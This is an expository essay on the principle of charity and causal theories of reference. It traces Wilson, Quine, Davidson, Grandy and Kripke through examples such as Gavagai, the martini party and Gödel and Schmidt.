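# Charity, causal reference and the content of belief

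## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers of language and mind disagree about what makes a word or a belief about one thing rather than another. Some hold that people mean and believe whatever makes the best overall sense of them, an idea usually called the principle of charity. Others hold that words and thoughts are about whatever they are causally connected to in the right way, even when the speaker is badly wrong about it. The disagreement is easiest to see when someone says something odd.

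Suppose Nadia says over dinner that Boris has never held elected office. Her host knows of two people called Boris: a mutual friend, who has never held elected office, and the former British prime minister. Nadia's words are the same whichever of them she is talking about, but her belief is true and unremarkable if it is about the friend, and strikingly false if it is about the politician. The two Borises come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), where the remark is only that Boris likes to party.

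The host can ask which Boris she means, and in ordinary life her reply will end the matter. But he has to assume that she uses the words in her reply as he does. Suppose she answers, "The one who was prime minister." She may be ignorant of British politics. Or she may use "elected office" only for posts that a whole country fills by direct vote, in which case she is right about the politician and just uses the phrase unusually. There are now three accounts of one sentence, each pairing a meaning with a belief that fits it.

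### Attitudes, contents and interpretations

In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, directed at a way things might be. Its content is what it represents as being so or, for a desire, what it aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of believing that there is eggplant for dinner and wanting there to be eggplant for dinner. These are two attitudes with the same content. Sentences also have contents, and a sincere speaker's sentence normally has the same content as the belief it expresses.

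Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or kind it is about. The content of a sentence depends partly on what its words refer to. If "Boris" referred to the politician instead of the friend, the content of Nadia's remark would change, and so would its truth, even though its words would stay the same.

A token is a single occurrence of a word or mental symbol. If Nadia says "Boris" twice, she produces two tokens of one name, and the two need not refer to the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reference gives the example of a speaker who names a hedgehog "Napoleon". After that, some of the speaker's tokens of "Napoleon" refer to the French general and others to the hedgehog. Many causal theorists suppose that thinking also uses symbols, in the brain. On that view, a thought about dogs contains a token of whatever symbol stands for dogs.

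An interpretation assigns contents to a subject's words and attitudes. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined interpreting a man called Karl radically, that is, without knowing at the start what Karl means or believes. He distinguished between learning which sentence Karl could use to express a belief and learning what the belief's content is. For example, someone could know that Karl could use the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express something he believes without knowing whether Karl believes that snow is white.

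Getting from the first to the second is hard because which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the person believes. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose method of interpretation did most to make charity famous, called a speaker's holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. Suppose a man shouts "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. The sentence may be true when a rabbit is there, and he believes that a rabbit is there, or it may be true when a hare is there, and he mistakes rabbits for hares. An observer who has only the shout and the rabbit to go on can't tell which.

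More observation is of limited help. If the man shouts "Gavagai!" at a rabbit in a hutch, the defender of the hare translation can add that the man thinks people keep hares in hutches. A defender can keep almost any strange translation by attributing enough strange beliefs to the speaker. The interpreter cannot work out the meanings without knowing the beliefs, or the beliefs without knowing the meanings, so she has to work out both together. For that she needs some rule about which combinations are better than others.

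### Two families of answer

According to the first kind of answer, interpretationism, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of the subject, and her words and attitudes have whatever contents that interpretation gives them. Its defenders appeal to the principle of charity, the rule that the better interpretation makes the subject more right or more reasonable. A person can be reasonable without being right (a man to whom everybody has lied may be perfectly reasonable in believing something false), and different versions of the principle favour one or the other. On any version, an interpreter must consider much more than whether a single remark is true. To work out whom Nadia means, the host considers what else she says and whether she looks surprised when the friend walks in. If she goes on to complain that Boris still owes her for the train tickets, the friend becomes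 the better candidate, because more of what she says and does then fits together.

The second kind of answer gives more weight to where a word or thought came from, or what brings it about. The usual comparison is with photographs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a picture of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, even though it looks just as much like Trudy and may not look much like either. In the same way, Nadia's remark is about the politician if her use of the name goes back to him in the right way. This holds even if she picked up the name from a conversation she mostly misheard, and even if her mistakes make the remark fit somebody else better. The words "in the right way" matter because not everything that helps to cause a picture is what it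 is a picture of. The camera factory also helped to bring about the picture of Judy.

Two rather different projects are called causal theories. One concerns public names. On the best-known account, which owes most to Saul Kripke, someone names an object and later speakers borrow the reference from the people they heard the name from, even if they cannot describe the bearer or remember who those people were. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, adds that people typically ground a name in its bearer many times, through perceptual encounters long after the first naming. He adds this partly to explain how a name can change its reference even though nobody can change how it was first given.

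An account of this sort takes minds for granted. According to Kripke, when a speaker applies "Napoleon" to the hedgehog, the speaker's intention to name the hedgehog makes it a new name, or at least a new use of the old one. But an intention is an attitude that already has a content. Relying on such an intention is acceptable in an account of how names work, but it doesn't help explain how intentions come to be about hedgehogs.

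The other project is to explain that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental content, its defenders start from a difference between thoughts and conventional signs. The percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction have their meanings because people gave them those meanings. A person can think about percentages, or about crossing a junction, without any such arrangement. So the theorist looks for a physical item in the brain, such as the firing of a particular group of neurons, and tries to say what gives it its content without relying on anything that already has content. In the crudest version, an item means *dog* because dogs cause it. The theorist then explains public language separately. Two reasons for starting with the mind are that thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication did, and that infants seem to represent a good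 deal before they can speak.

A philosopher can accept one project without the other. One could also combine them by holding that causal chains fix what names refer to and that charity fixes the contents of the intentions that keep the chains going.

### How to find out, and what makes it so

Nadia's host wants to know how to find out which Boris she means. A philosopher may instead want to know what makes it the case that she means that one. The first question is evidential and the second is constitutive. They are easy to confuse here, though nobody would confuse them for most subjects. For example, a strong family likeness is decent evidence that a man is somebody's father, but it doesn't make him the father.

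Lewis asked of Karl, "how do the facts determine these facts?" The first "facts" are all the physical facts about Karl, including his whole history and the particles that compose him. The second are the facts about what he believes, desires and means. Lewis set aside the question of how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs. He imagined a mighty knower who has all the physical information and works out the rest, but only to dramatise the problem. He assumed that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in their beliefs. If the physical facts leave something open about what Karl believes, they leave it open for both Karls.

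An account of content has more to do on the constitutive reading. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set out two conditions for a version of interpretationism that tries to ground everything in physical fact. It must rule out deviant cases, in which all the physical facts stay the same but the subject believes something different. It must also avoid circularity, so it cannot stop at a further mental state whose content it leaves unexplained. Causal theorists of mental symbols accept much the same ban on circularity.

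Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also note that if three people with different beliefs and desires each interpret the same subject charitably, they will probably arrive at three different results. This is a familiar nuisance for someone using charity as a method of inquiry, but it is much more serious for someone who holds that the charitable interpretation *makes* the subject's beliefs what they are, since there is then no single charitable interpretation to determine them.

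Davidson is harder to classify than Lewis. He starts with the sentences a speaker holds true and asks what they mean and what the speaker believes, which Lewis treated as one part of a larger problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Davidson, he is giving a general account of how mental content is determined. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find passages that suggest a less realist view, on which interpreting people partly constructs the facts about what they mean. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that Davidson begins from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports. The objection is understandable, because even if an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right to get started, it does not obviously follow that speakers are mostly right, still less that having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way.

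An author may therefore answer only one of the two questions, and two authors who seem to disagree may not. A field linguist can use charity as a working rule and also think that causal history determines what the words she is studying refer to. A causal theorist can explain what makes a symbol mean *dog* and have no advice for the linguist. They disagree only if both are making claims about what gives words or symbols their meaning.

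### Room for error

People have false beliefs, and any account of content has to allow for them. This is a substantive requirement, because some kinds of meaning do not allow for falsehood. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke, there is fire. In the same sense, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" and the corresponding thought both mean that she has measles, whether or not she does.

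Causal accounts of mental symbols have trouble explaining error. Suppose dogs cause a certain symbol to occur in someone's brain, and occasionally a fox seen in bad light causes it too. If every cause counts towards the symbol's meaning, the symbol means *dog or fox*, and the person who saw the fox made no mistake. Even a blow to the head that set off the symbol would become part of what it means. Philosophers call the occurrence caused by the fox a wild token. To say that the symbol means *dog* and that the person mistook a fox for a dog, the causal theorist needs a principled reason for leaving the wild token's cause out of the meaning.

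Interpretationists can face a similar problem. If the best interpretation were simply the one that made the subject's remarks true, Nadia would be talking about the friend just because that makes her right, and nobody could be wrong about a named person as long as somebody else fitted the description. Lewis called it a crude version of charity merely to give Karl our own beliefs wherever the other constraints allow. He thought it more charitable to ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Similarly, the interpreter in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Davidson ascribes a belief she thinks false when what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable.

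An account can also allow too much error. Suppose someone claims that Nadia believes, of the former prime minister, that he is forty kilometres long and good for trout. The natural response is that she is talking about a river. An interpretationist can explain this response, because ascribing that belief about a man makes nothing she says or does easier to understand. For a causal theorist of names, who or what she is talking about depends on the causal chain behind her use of "Boris". If the chain goes back to the politician, and no new naming has come in between, then either she has a bizarre belief about him or there is a limit to how wrong she can be about him and still refer to him, in which case the theorist has to say where that limit lies.

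Interpretationists also have to limit the allowances they make. Lewis bases his allowances for Karl's errors on Karl's actual history, so an interpreter cannot invent a past to excuse whatever she likes. But Lewis also lets training change how Karl reasons and what he values. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or may have learned to like raw eel. The more such differences an interpreter allows, the more beliefs and desires she could ascribe to Karl on the same history, and the less charity helps her choose among them.

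## Charity becomes a theory of interpretation, 1959–1975

The phrase "principle of charity" comes from Neil Wilson's "Substances without Substrata" (1959), a paper about metaphysics. Wilson wanted to reject the idea that a thing is something over and above its properties. He asked what the world would be like if Brutus had all of Caesar's properties and Caesar had all of Brutus's, and answered that it would be exactly as it is. To defend that answer, he needed an account of names on which "Caesar" is tied to a man only by what is true of him. He developed this account through an example about a man called Charles, which Siantonas (2023) reconstructs in detail in *Knowledge and Content*.

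### Charles and Caesar

Charles says five things about Caesar: that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. Boudica led a British revolt against Rome about a century after Caesar's death. An interpreter understands every word Charles uses except "Caesar" and knows no Roman history. She examines every individual in the universe and finds one man who fits the first four descriptions and a different man who was married to Boudica.

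Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. Write F₁ to F₅ for the five descriptions, and let Fᵢ(x) be 1 if description i is true of individual x and 0 if it is not. Then every individual has a score:

score(x) = F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₃(x) + F₄(x) + F₅(x)

"Caesar" refers to whoever scores highest. Julius Caesar scores 4 and Boudica's husband scores 1, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about Caesar's marriage. If two individuals tie for the highest score, the rule doesn't determine which one "Caesar" refers to.

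Wilson did not argue for the rule directly, but Siantonas suggests two arguments on his behalf. One is that a word's meaning depends on its use, and Charles uses "Caesar" to talk about a man who did these five things, so whoever fits that description most closely is the best candidate. The other treats Charles's statements as if they introduced the name, as though he had said "let 'Caesar' stand for whoever conquered Gaul" and so on. Both arguments depend on the interpreter already knowing what "conquered Gaul" means, so the rule is no use to someone facing a whole language that nobody has translated.

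The rule also takes no account of how Charles came by his opinions. Siantonas imagines that he once memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and has since happened to forget most of the false ones. We can extend the example by supposing that all four falsehoods were true of Boudica's husband. The two men would then have tied at first, with four sentences true of each, and the rule would implausibly imply that Charles came to refer to Caesar by forgetting three sentences that were true of somebody else.

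Wilson named the principle of charity, as Griffin pointed out in *Charity Begins Much Earlier Than Supposed* to logic teachers who had traced the name to a 1973 textbook. Wilson may not have originated the idea, however. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, says that Willard Van Orman Quine, the Harvard philosopher who taught Davidson, was using it before Wilson published.

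### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has ever met. She has no interpreter and knows no related language. She can observe only what affects people's senses and what they then do, including what they say. Quine called her task radical translation.

In Quine's example, a linguist hears a man shout "Gavagai!" at a rabbit and writes down "Rabbit" as a guess at the meaning. She can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer one remark at a time, so she may never learn that someone who said the sentence for "Rabbit" would also have agreed to the one for "Animal". She has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and see whether people agree, which requires knowing how they express agreement. If they reply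 "Evet" or "Yok", Quine suggests repeating their own remarks back to them to see which reply is more common, since that one probably means "yes". This method assumes that people usually agree with what they have said.

Once she can recognise assent and dissent, she can investigate what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. This is the pair of two classes, the stimulations that would prompt a given speaker to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent. For vision, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. A stimulation that merely accompanies assent does not count. A man who knows that his friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent to that all day, whatever he sees, so what he sees does not prompt his answer. To show that a stimulation prompts assent, the linguist needs a case in which the man dissents, receives the stimulation,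 and then assents to the same question.

Quine defined stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same reply. But stimulus meaning belongs to whole sentences, and it leaves open what the words in them refer to. A rabbit and a brief stage of a rabbit's life stimulate the eye in the same way, so a linguist who matches "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" still doesn't know whether the native word is true of rabbits or of their stages. Quine went further and argued that incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything speakers are disposed to say.

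Quine thought the linguist could do better with the words that logicians call truth functions. A word expresses negation if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. It expresses conjunction if people assent to a compound sentence formed with it exactly when they are prepared to assent to each part, and alternation (the logician's "or") if they dissent from the compound exactly when they are prepared to dissent from each part. He restricted the tests to short sentences because long ones confuse people, and their confusion isn't evidence of what the words mean.

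These tests count against the claim, once popular in anthropology, that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality" and accept contradictions. Suppose a traveller reports that the locals assent to a sentence he translates as "p and not p". If he has "and" right, they also assent to "p" and to "not p". But if he has "not" right, anyone who assents to "p" dissents from "not p". So he has mistranslated one of the two words. Quine compares the Spanish "No hay nada", which is roughly "there is not nothing" word for word. Here "no" and "nada" together form a single negative, so the sentence is not evidence that Spanish speakers reject the law of double negation.

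Quine explained the general idea as common sense: "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". In a footnote to this remark he cites Wilson's principle of charity, but his own principle is quite different. Wilson's principle determines the referent by itself, whereas Quine's linguist translates mostly by matching stimulus meanings and uses charity to decide when to recheck her work. Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than a miracle. The linguist also has to weigh two unlikely explanations. A whole people could make the same elementary mistake in logic, but it's much more likely that she has mistranslated them. If her translation gives them strange views about how the world began, she has less reason to suspect it, because that sort of error is not especially unlikely.

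Gibson defends, somewhat tentatively, a stronger reading on which charity is part of what makes a translation correct. *Word and Object* partly supports both this reading and the weaker one. Quine says that once a construction passes the tests for negation or conjunction, we can ask for nothing more in order to understand it, so there can be no hidden fact that the people accept contradictions after all. But his remark about silliness concerns only what is likely, so it leaves open that people sometimes do hold silly beliefs. The stronger reading therefore looks right for the logical words, and the weaker one for most of the rest of the language.

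Charity can also be too easy for a translator to achieve. Quine mentions that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently in different places. If translators may do this whenever they like, they will never have to attribute a contradiction to anyone. To prevent this, a translator must treat each word as making the same contribution to every sentence in which it occurs, unless there is independent reason to think it ambiguous.

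### What a theory of truth delivers

Davidson built that requirement in from the start. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson asked what knowledge would let someone understand another person's speech, and what evidence, described without taking meaning for granted, could support that knowledge. His answer to the first question was a theory of truth for the speaker's language, of the kind that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski had devised for formal languages.

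Such a theory has a finite number of axioms. For a scrap of German they might be these:

- "Schnee" refers to snow, and "Gras" refers to grass.
- "Ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if it is white, and "ist grün" applies to a thing if and only if it is green.
- A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
- A sentence made by putting "und" between two sentences is true if and only if both of them are true.

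The first three axioms together imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call a result of this form a T-sentence. With the fourth axiom we can also derive that "Schnee ist weiss und Gras ist grün" is true if and only if snow is white and grass is green. Since we can keep adding "und", the theory gives truth conditions for infinitely many sentences. Davidson wanted this because people have finite minds but can understand sentences they have never met.

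Tarski had required that the English half of each T-sentence translate the German half. Davidson required only that the T-sentences be true, because translation was part of what he hoped to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Davidson sets out an objection. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. A theory could imply this and pass Davidson's test, even though it gets the meaning of the sentence wrong.

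Davidson had two replies. First, an interpreter tests the whole theory, so a wrong axiom affects many other sentences. If "Schnee" referred to grass, Germans who point at a snowdrift and say "Das ist Schnee" would be saying something false. Second, T-sentences are supposed to be laws, which also hold in situations that have not arisen. If snow were some other colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

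The first reply works only if people who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" are usually right. If they could just as easily be wrong, their remark is no evidence against taking "Schnee" to mean grass. So the interpreter has to rely on charity before testing any axiom.

### From "Es regnet" to a language

Davidson's second question was about evidence. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he describes an interpreter who knows no German listening to a man called Kurt. She first tries to identify the sentences Kurt holds true. She can do this before she understands any of them, because she can often tell that he is asserting something without knowing what. She starts from the idealisation that most of his utterances are sincere assertions. Siantonas suggests how she might correct this. If the people around him laugh, Kurt may have been joking. If they react angrily and he angrily repeats himself,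 he probably holds the sentence true.

Next she looks for circumstances that go with particular sentences. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" only when it is raining near him. One cloudy day, somebody across the room sees condensation running down the window and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is standing beside the window, contradicts him. Observations like these support the generalisation that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining.

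This is still a fact about Kurt, and the interpreter wants a fact about the sentence, namely that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The second does not follow from the first, because "Es regnet" might mean that the weather is dry, and Kurt might be wrong about the weather every day. Davidson's principle of charity rules this out by telling the interpreter to interpret Kurt and his neighbours so that, as far as she can tell, they are right as often as possible. Assuming that they are usually right, the circumstances in which they hold a sentence true are evidence of the conditions under which it *is* true.

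The correlation between "Es regnet" and rain near Kurt is not conclusive evidence of what the sentence means. Whenever it rains near him, drops of water also strike the ground and the current hour will last sixty minutes, so "Es regnet" is correlated with these facts too. The interpreter can guess that Kurt notices the rain, but she needs the rest of the language to check. If "Regen" appears in sentences about clouds and umbrellas and never in sentences about clocks, she can rule out the sixty minutes.

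Speakers hold many sentences true regardless of their surroundings. Kurt, for example, will hold a sentence about the Thirty Years' War true whatever the weather. To interpret such a sentence, the interpreter uses what she has learned about its words from other sentences. She chooses among the remaining possibilities so that the sentences these people hold true are, on the whole, true. She ends up with axioms for the whole vocabulary. These will probably make a few of the early correlations look like coincidences, and she then revises those correlations.

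This is the first stage at which she needs to attribute beliefs that differ from the facts. The man across the room held "Es regnet" true when it was not raining. She can say that he mistook condensation for rain, which makes him wrong once but makes sense of everything else. It would be much more complicated to make him right by deciding that he uses the sentence to mean "it is raining or there is condensation on the window". Kurt, who speaks the same language, would then have been wrong to contradict him, and every other sentence about rain would need similar changes.

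### Two arguments for charity

Davidson thought that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. Siantonas finds two arguments for this in Davidson's papers and notes that Davidson does not seem to have distinguished them.

The first is about what it takes to be a candidate for interpretation at all. If we could not interpret a creature's noises as expressing beliefs that are mostly consistent, and mostly true by our own standards, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs or was saying anything. Around the same time, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson used similar reasoning against the idea that some people might think in ways so alien that nobody else could ever translate them.

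Gibson distinguishes two principles in Davidson's early papers. A maximisation principle requires us to make the speaker as right as possible, while a threshold principle requires only that a speaker be right to some considerable extent. Even if we accept its premise, the first argument supports at most the threshold principle. A creature that is right about three quarters of what it talks about is well worth interpreting, and the argument gives no reason to prefer an interpretation that makes it right about four fifths.

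The argument also concerns only the reasons an observer would have, so it bears on the evidential question but not the constitutive one. To answer the constitutive question, Davidson needs a further premise, for instance that nothing about what a person means could be hidden from every possible interpreter. Many philosophers would reject that premise.

Gibson objects to the wider claim that anything with beliefs and desires must largely obey the norms of rationality. He argues that a part of the mind could have beliefs and desires and still violate those norms most of the time, and offers Freud's id as a model. He does not claim that Freud was right, but he thinks that if such a thing is even scientifically possible, rationality is not a condition of having beliefs and desires. One natural reply is that we understand the id only as part of a person who is fairly sensible as a whole. That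 reply keeps the rationality requirement for people but gives it up for parts of a mind.

The second argument starts from single beliefs. Suppose someone wrongly says that there is milk in the fridge. To take this as a mistake about milk and a fridge, we have to assume that she believes various other things, such as that there is a fridge in the house and that fridges are cold. Without enough of these beliefs, we could not tell what she is mistaken about. Davidson thought that there must be endless true beliefs about a thing before anyone can have a false one about it. If he was right, a person could not be wrong about nearly everything, because her beliefs would then not be about anything.

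The argument convincingly shows that I can't be wrong about fridges if I have no idea what a fridge is. But it doesn't show that the surrounding beliefs have to be *mostly true*. A child might think that fridges are alive, breathe out winter air and sleep when the door is shut. Many of her opinions about fridges are false, but she is still clearly talking about fridges, partly because she points at one. She doesn't have to accept any particular list of truths, and Davidson did not offer one. A causal theorist will say that the pointing matters more than any list.

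One of Davidson's own examples shows the difficulty. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he doubted whether the ancients believed that this earth is flat. The earth is one of several large bodies going round a star, and Davidson argued that if someone believed none of this, they were so wrong about the earth that it's unclear whether they were thinking about it at all.

Siantonas objects that it was reasonable to believe the earth was flat until people had good evidence against it, such as reports that travellers in distant places see different stars. Aristotle argued against the view and named Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus as holding it. If Davidson's doubt is justified, Aristotle was wrong about what his opponents thought. Siantonas says it is more charitable to Aristotle to accept that they believed what he said they believed.

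This is a good objection to any version of charity based only on whether beliefs are true. It doesn't apply to a version based on whether the subject's beliefs were reasonable given the available evidence. It's also doubtful that Davidson's conclusion follows even if only truth matters. The ancients ploughed the earth, dug wells in it and knew many truths about its rivers and mountains. To conclude that they weren't thinking about the earth, we would have to give astronomy much more weight than farming, and Davidson gives no reason to do so.

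### Why beliefs cannot simply be counted

Wilson's rule avoids such questions by giving every sentence one point. That works for Charles because Wilson gives us a list of five sentences. Suppose Charles also says that Boudica was Caesar's wife, that she had a husband called Caesar, that Caesar and Boudica were a married couple, and that Caesar married a woman called Boudica. Boudica's husband now scores 5 and Julius Caesar still scores 4, so the name's reference has changed even though Charles has learned nothing new.

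We could fix this by counting beliefs instead of sentences, so that all five remarks about the marriage count once, but only if we already know what the sentences mean, since otherwise we can't tell which ones express the same belief. Wilson's interpreter can count this way because "Caesar" is the only word she lacks, but Davidson's can't, because she is still trying to find out what the sentences mean.

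A further problem is that if a person's beliefs include whatever she would agree to without a moment's thought, she can easily have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. If she correctly believes that there are fewer than ten people in the room, she also correctly believes that there are fewer than eleven, fewer than twelve, and so on without end. If she also thinks that 7 is the largest prime number, she is committed to the false beliefs that 11 is not prime, that 13 is not prime, and so on for infinitely many other primes.

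Taking the proportion of truths instead of the number doesn't help. If we list her beliefs with nine truths before each falsehood, 90 per cent of the list is true however far we go, but if we list the same beliefs with nine falsehoods before each truth, the figure is 10 per cent. No ordering is the correct one, so there is no fact about what proportion of her beliefs is true. "Most of what people believe is true" therefore has no definite sense without some way of choosing or weighting the beliefs.

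Davidson begins the 1973 paper by telling the interpreter to maximise agreement and ends by telling her to optimise it, considering which errors are intelligible and how likely different kinds of mistake are rather than just counting them. An interpretation on which Kurt makes six slips in long division may be better than one on which he makes a single mistake about whether he has a head.

We can't write this into Wilson's formula by weighting each sentence so that a baffling error counts more than an ordinary one, because the weights can't be fixed in advance. Whether it is baffling that the man across the room held "Es regnet" true depends on what else he believed, such as that the streaks were on the outside of the glass or that the forecast was bad. Those beliefs are part of the interpretation that the weights were supposed to help us choose. So the interpreter has to compare whole interpretations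 rather than score them a sentence at a time.

Davidson gave no formula for that comparison, for good reasons, but this leaves the interpreter with a lot to decide. Two interpreters who agree on every observation may disagree about whether a strange opinion of Kurt's is an understandable mistake or a sign of mistranslation, and the instruction to "optimise agreement" will not settle the question. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, also published in 1973, they can ask something more definite, namely what they would have believed in Kurt's place.

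## The causal theory of reference and the first counterexamples, 1970–1977

Richard Grandy, an American philosopher, proposed the principle of humanity in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). He thought we translate what people say mainly to predict what they will do. Prediction would be fairly easy if we already knew their beliefs and desires, but we hope to learn those from the translation. We do know how our own beliefs and desires are related, so Grandy advised using ourselves as the model. The better translation is the one on which the other person thinks and wants roughly what we would in his place.

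Siantonas gives the example of a man at his wedding. On one translation, he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy, and we can guess that he will dance anyway. On another, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes this will halve the number of shots Leeds United have on goal, and nobody could say what he will do next. The abacus translation is useless for Grandy's purpose, and would be even if the belief about Leeds United were true.

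### The man with a martini

Grandy's main example against truth-maximising charity takes place at a party. Paul arrives and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who has a martini but is not a philosopher. A philosopher is also drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul's remark is false if it is about the man in front of him and true if it is about the man in the garden. An interpreter who maximises truth therefore has to say that Paul means the man in the garden. This is plainly wrong, because Paul means the man he is looking at and has mistaken him for a philosopher.

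The principle of humanity gives the right answer. If we had just walked in, we would have no opinions about an unseen stranger in the garden, but we might easily misjudge a stranger in front of us because he looked like somebody we knew.

A defender of truth-maximising charity can object that Paul believes many things about the man besides what he has said. He may believe that the man with the martini has grey hair and is about to finish his drink. If these beliefs are true only of the man in front of him, then taking Paul to be talking about that man makes more of his beliefs true. But suppose Paul has left his glasses at home, and everything he gets wrong about the man in front of him happens to fit the philosopher outside. Paul is still talking about the man he is looking at. Yet almost the only belief that is true of that man and not of the philosopher is that Paul can see him, and this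 is a belief about how the two of them are connected.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends charity differently. He thinks we should use the principle to work out what words like "martini" and "philosopher" stand for, and treat whom Paul has in mind when he uses a phrase containing them as a separate question. This protects the principle as a rule about words. But Paul also has a belief about somebody, and a philosopher who wants charity to fix the contents of beliefs still has to explain whom that belief is about.

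According to Siantonas, Grandy said that we wouldn't credit Paul with a belief about the philosopher in the garden because we hold a causal theory of belief. Paul has no causal connection to that philosopher, so he has no beliefs about him. Knowledge requires belief, so there is a causal condition on knowing things about people too. Since we translate Paul's words to fit the beliefs we ascribe to him, the condition also applies to what his words refer to.

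Grandy reached a causal condition on reference by thinking about how to interpret people well, so charity and causal accounts need not be rivals. His argument more clearly supports a conclusion about how we *ascribe* beliefs than one about what makes a belief be about one man and not another. Jackman notes that Grandy called the principle of humanity a "pragmatic constraint", which we could do without if we knew all the physical and design facts. When we apply the principle, we also assume that in Paul's place *we* would be thinking about the man in front of us, so it can't explain what would make our thought be about him.

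### Naming and borrowing

Kripke had already sketched the causal connection for names in lectures he gave in 1970 and published in 1972 as *Naming and Necessity*. He was arguing against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. In the version that John Searle and Peter Strawson had popularized, the bearer has to fit only enough of the descriptions, so a speaker can be wrong about some of them.

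Wilson's rule is close to this view but not quite the same. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs about Aristotle, seven of them true of one man and at most six true of anyone else. Jackman points out that Wilson's rule picks the man with seven, although most of the fifteen beliefs are false of him. On the version Kripke attacked, the name would not refer to anyone, because a majority of the descriptions must be true of someone for it to refer.

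In Kripke's alternative, someone first singles out an object, usually by pointing to it and sometimes by describing it, and gives it a name. Parents name a baby, for example, and use the name when they talk to friends. The friends use it with other people, who may never meet the child. Decades later, someone who knows nothing about her can still refer to her by name, because that speaker's use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to the baby.

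For Kripke, a new speaker extends the chain only if, on learning the name, she intends to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. A speaker who names a hedgehog "Napoleon" has no such intention, and so starts a new chain. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, stresses a refinement by Devitt, who requires the intention only when the speaker learns the name. Afterwards she can use it without thinking about its source.

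Raatikainen also warns against a common misreading, on which a name refers to whatever causes someone to say it. If a friend's question prompts me to say "Aristotle", I'm not talking about my friend or his question. The relevant causes are those by which I acquired the name.

### Gödel and Schmidt

Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which means roughly that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can yield every truth of arithmetic. Many people who have heard of him know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to suppose that Gödel didn't prove it. A man called Schmidt did the work, and many years ago his body turned up in Vienna in mysterious circumstances. His friend Gödel somehow got hold of the manuscript, and the world has credited Gödel with the proof ever since. (Kripke made the story up, and nobody suspects the real Gödel of anything.)

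Now take Petra, who once attended a logic class and has four opinions about Gödel:

- He was a man.
- He worked in Vienna.
- He proved that arithmetic is incomplete.
- He was the first person to find a proof of this.

If Kripke's story were true, all four would be true of Schmidt and only the first two would be true of Gödel. According to Wilson's rule, Petra has therefore been talking about Schmidt all along, and she is right that "Gödel" proved the theorem. Kripke thought this was clearly wrong. Petra is talking about Gödel, and she believes something false about him because he deceived everybody.

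The rule has another odd consequence. Gödel's biographer knows whom he married, where he lived and what he was like at dinner, so Gödel fits the biographer's descriptions much better than Schmidt does. By this rule, the biographer's "Gödel" therefore refers to Gödel, and Petra's refers to Schmidt. If the biographer discovers the theft and tells Petra, "Gödel didn't prove it," she can reply, "Yes, he did," and both of them will be right. But surely they disagree, and only the biographer is right.

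Errors of this kind also arise in ordinary cases, without a stolen manuscript. In Raatikainen's examples, a speaker may know Columbus only as the first European in America, a description that fits some unknown Viking. Another may think of Einstein only as the inventor of the atomic bomb, which fits Robert Oppenheimer if it fits anyone. Nobody thinks these speakers are talking about a Viking or Oppenheimer. Speakers can also know too little. Someone who can say only that Feynman was "some physicist" has said something true of thousands of people, who all tie under Wilson's rule.

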